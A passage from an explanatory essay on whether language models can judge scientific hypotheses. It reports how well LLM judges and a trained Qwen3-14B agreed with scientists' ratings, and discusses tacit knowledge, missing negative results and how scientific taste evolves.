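Co-Scientist's tournament depends on an LLM's ability to recognise good ideas. Bao and his colleagues had three LLMs rate the hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. None of the correlations with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The LLMs gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle, and telling them to use extreme scores hardly helped.

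They then tested the judges on pairs of hypotheses to which the same scientist had given different ratings. The table shows how often each judge preferred the same hypothesis as the scientist. Guessing would match the scientist's preference 50 percent of the time.

| Judge | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
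| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea separately | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the two directly | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

An LLM that does worse than guessing is probably giving both ideas the same score, which counts as a wrong answer, so much of the poor performance came from the scoring method. When asked directly which of two ideas was better, o4-mini Deep Research agreed with the scientists about as often as two reviewers of the same conference papers agree with each other, which Bao and his colleagues put at 61 percent. This supports Co-Scientist's design, since its tournament compares hypotheses directly. But the LLMs' preferences changed when the researchers reworded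 the question, so such comparisons are not very dependable.

The last two rows matter more for Collins. Qwen3-14B is a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained versions of it to give each idea a score r, adjusting the weights so that the idea a scientist preferred would get the higher score. The model's probability that a scientist prefers idea A to idea B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

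which is the Elo formula on a different scale. After training on a few thousand scientists' preferences, it predicted other scientists' preferences better than much larger models did.

Scientists' taste in ideas may well be tacit knowledge, and a model learned a useful part of it from examples, without joining a laboratory. It learned social scientists' taste nearly as well as biologists', with a clear gap only on novelty. If taste were much harder to learn in fields where people disagree, the difference between the two fields should have been larger. The model was only 60 to 70 percent accurate, but some of its errors must come from differences between individual scientists that no amount of socialisation would remove.

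### Socialisation or training?

The older models' ideas seem to have been narrow mainly because of how the models were trained. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas, although no one had socialised them any further. Instructions may also help. Co-Scientist, for example, prompts its evolution agent to look for hypotheses that differ from the existing ones.

The shortage of null hypotheses is closer to what Collins has in mind. Bao and his colleagues trace it to knowledge that is rarely published: failed experiments, rejected grant applications, abandoned notebooks and the "tacit kill lists" of ideas that people in a laboratory know not to pursue. A model that was not trained on this knowledge lacks the information to predict which null results would surprise a specialist. Gottweis and his colleagues also list the lack of negative results as a limitation of Co-Scientist. But the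 missing knowledge is relational tacit knowledge, which training could supply. Bao and his colleagues suggest training models on laboratory notebooks, replication archives and registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the results are known. A laboratory could start by giving an agent a list of the laboratory's own failures.

They think models also lack curiosity, because developers train them to predict text and not to look for what is most worth finding out. To remedy this, they propose a system that seeks out anomalies and collects new data. This resembles Zahavy's proposal to let a machine experiment in a simulated world, and neither proposal involves the machine joining a scientific community.

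On one point, though, Bao and his colleagues nearly agree with Collins. They write that a model can learn a field's current taste, but that it is harder to capture the practice "that lets taste *evolve*", which they attribute to expert communities. The Qwen model, for example, learned what scientists liked at the time of the survey. If a discovery changed what they found plausible, the model would keep favoring the old sort of idea until somebody collected new ratings.

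Scientists' own ratings have a similar bias. They preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and an idea's probability affected their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its novelty did. A hypothesis that required a field to change its standards would probably have scored badly, whoever proposed it. In early 2023, Penadés's team still believed that a cf-PICI could take its tail only from a phage in the same cell, so its members might well have rated the explanation they later confirmed as improbable.
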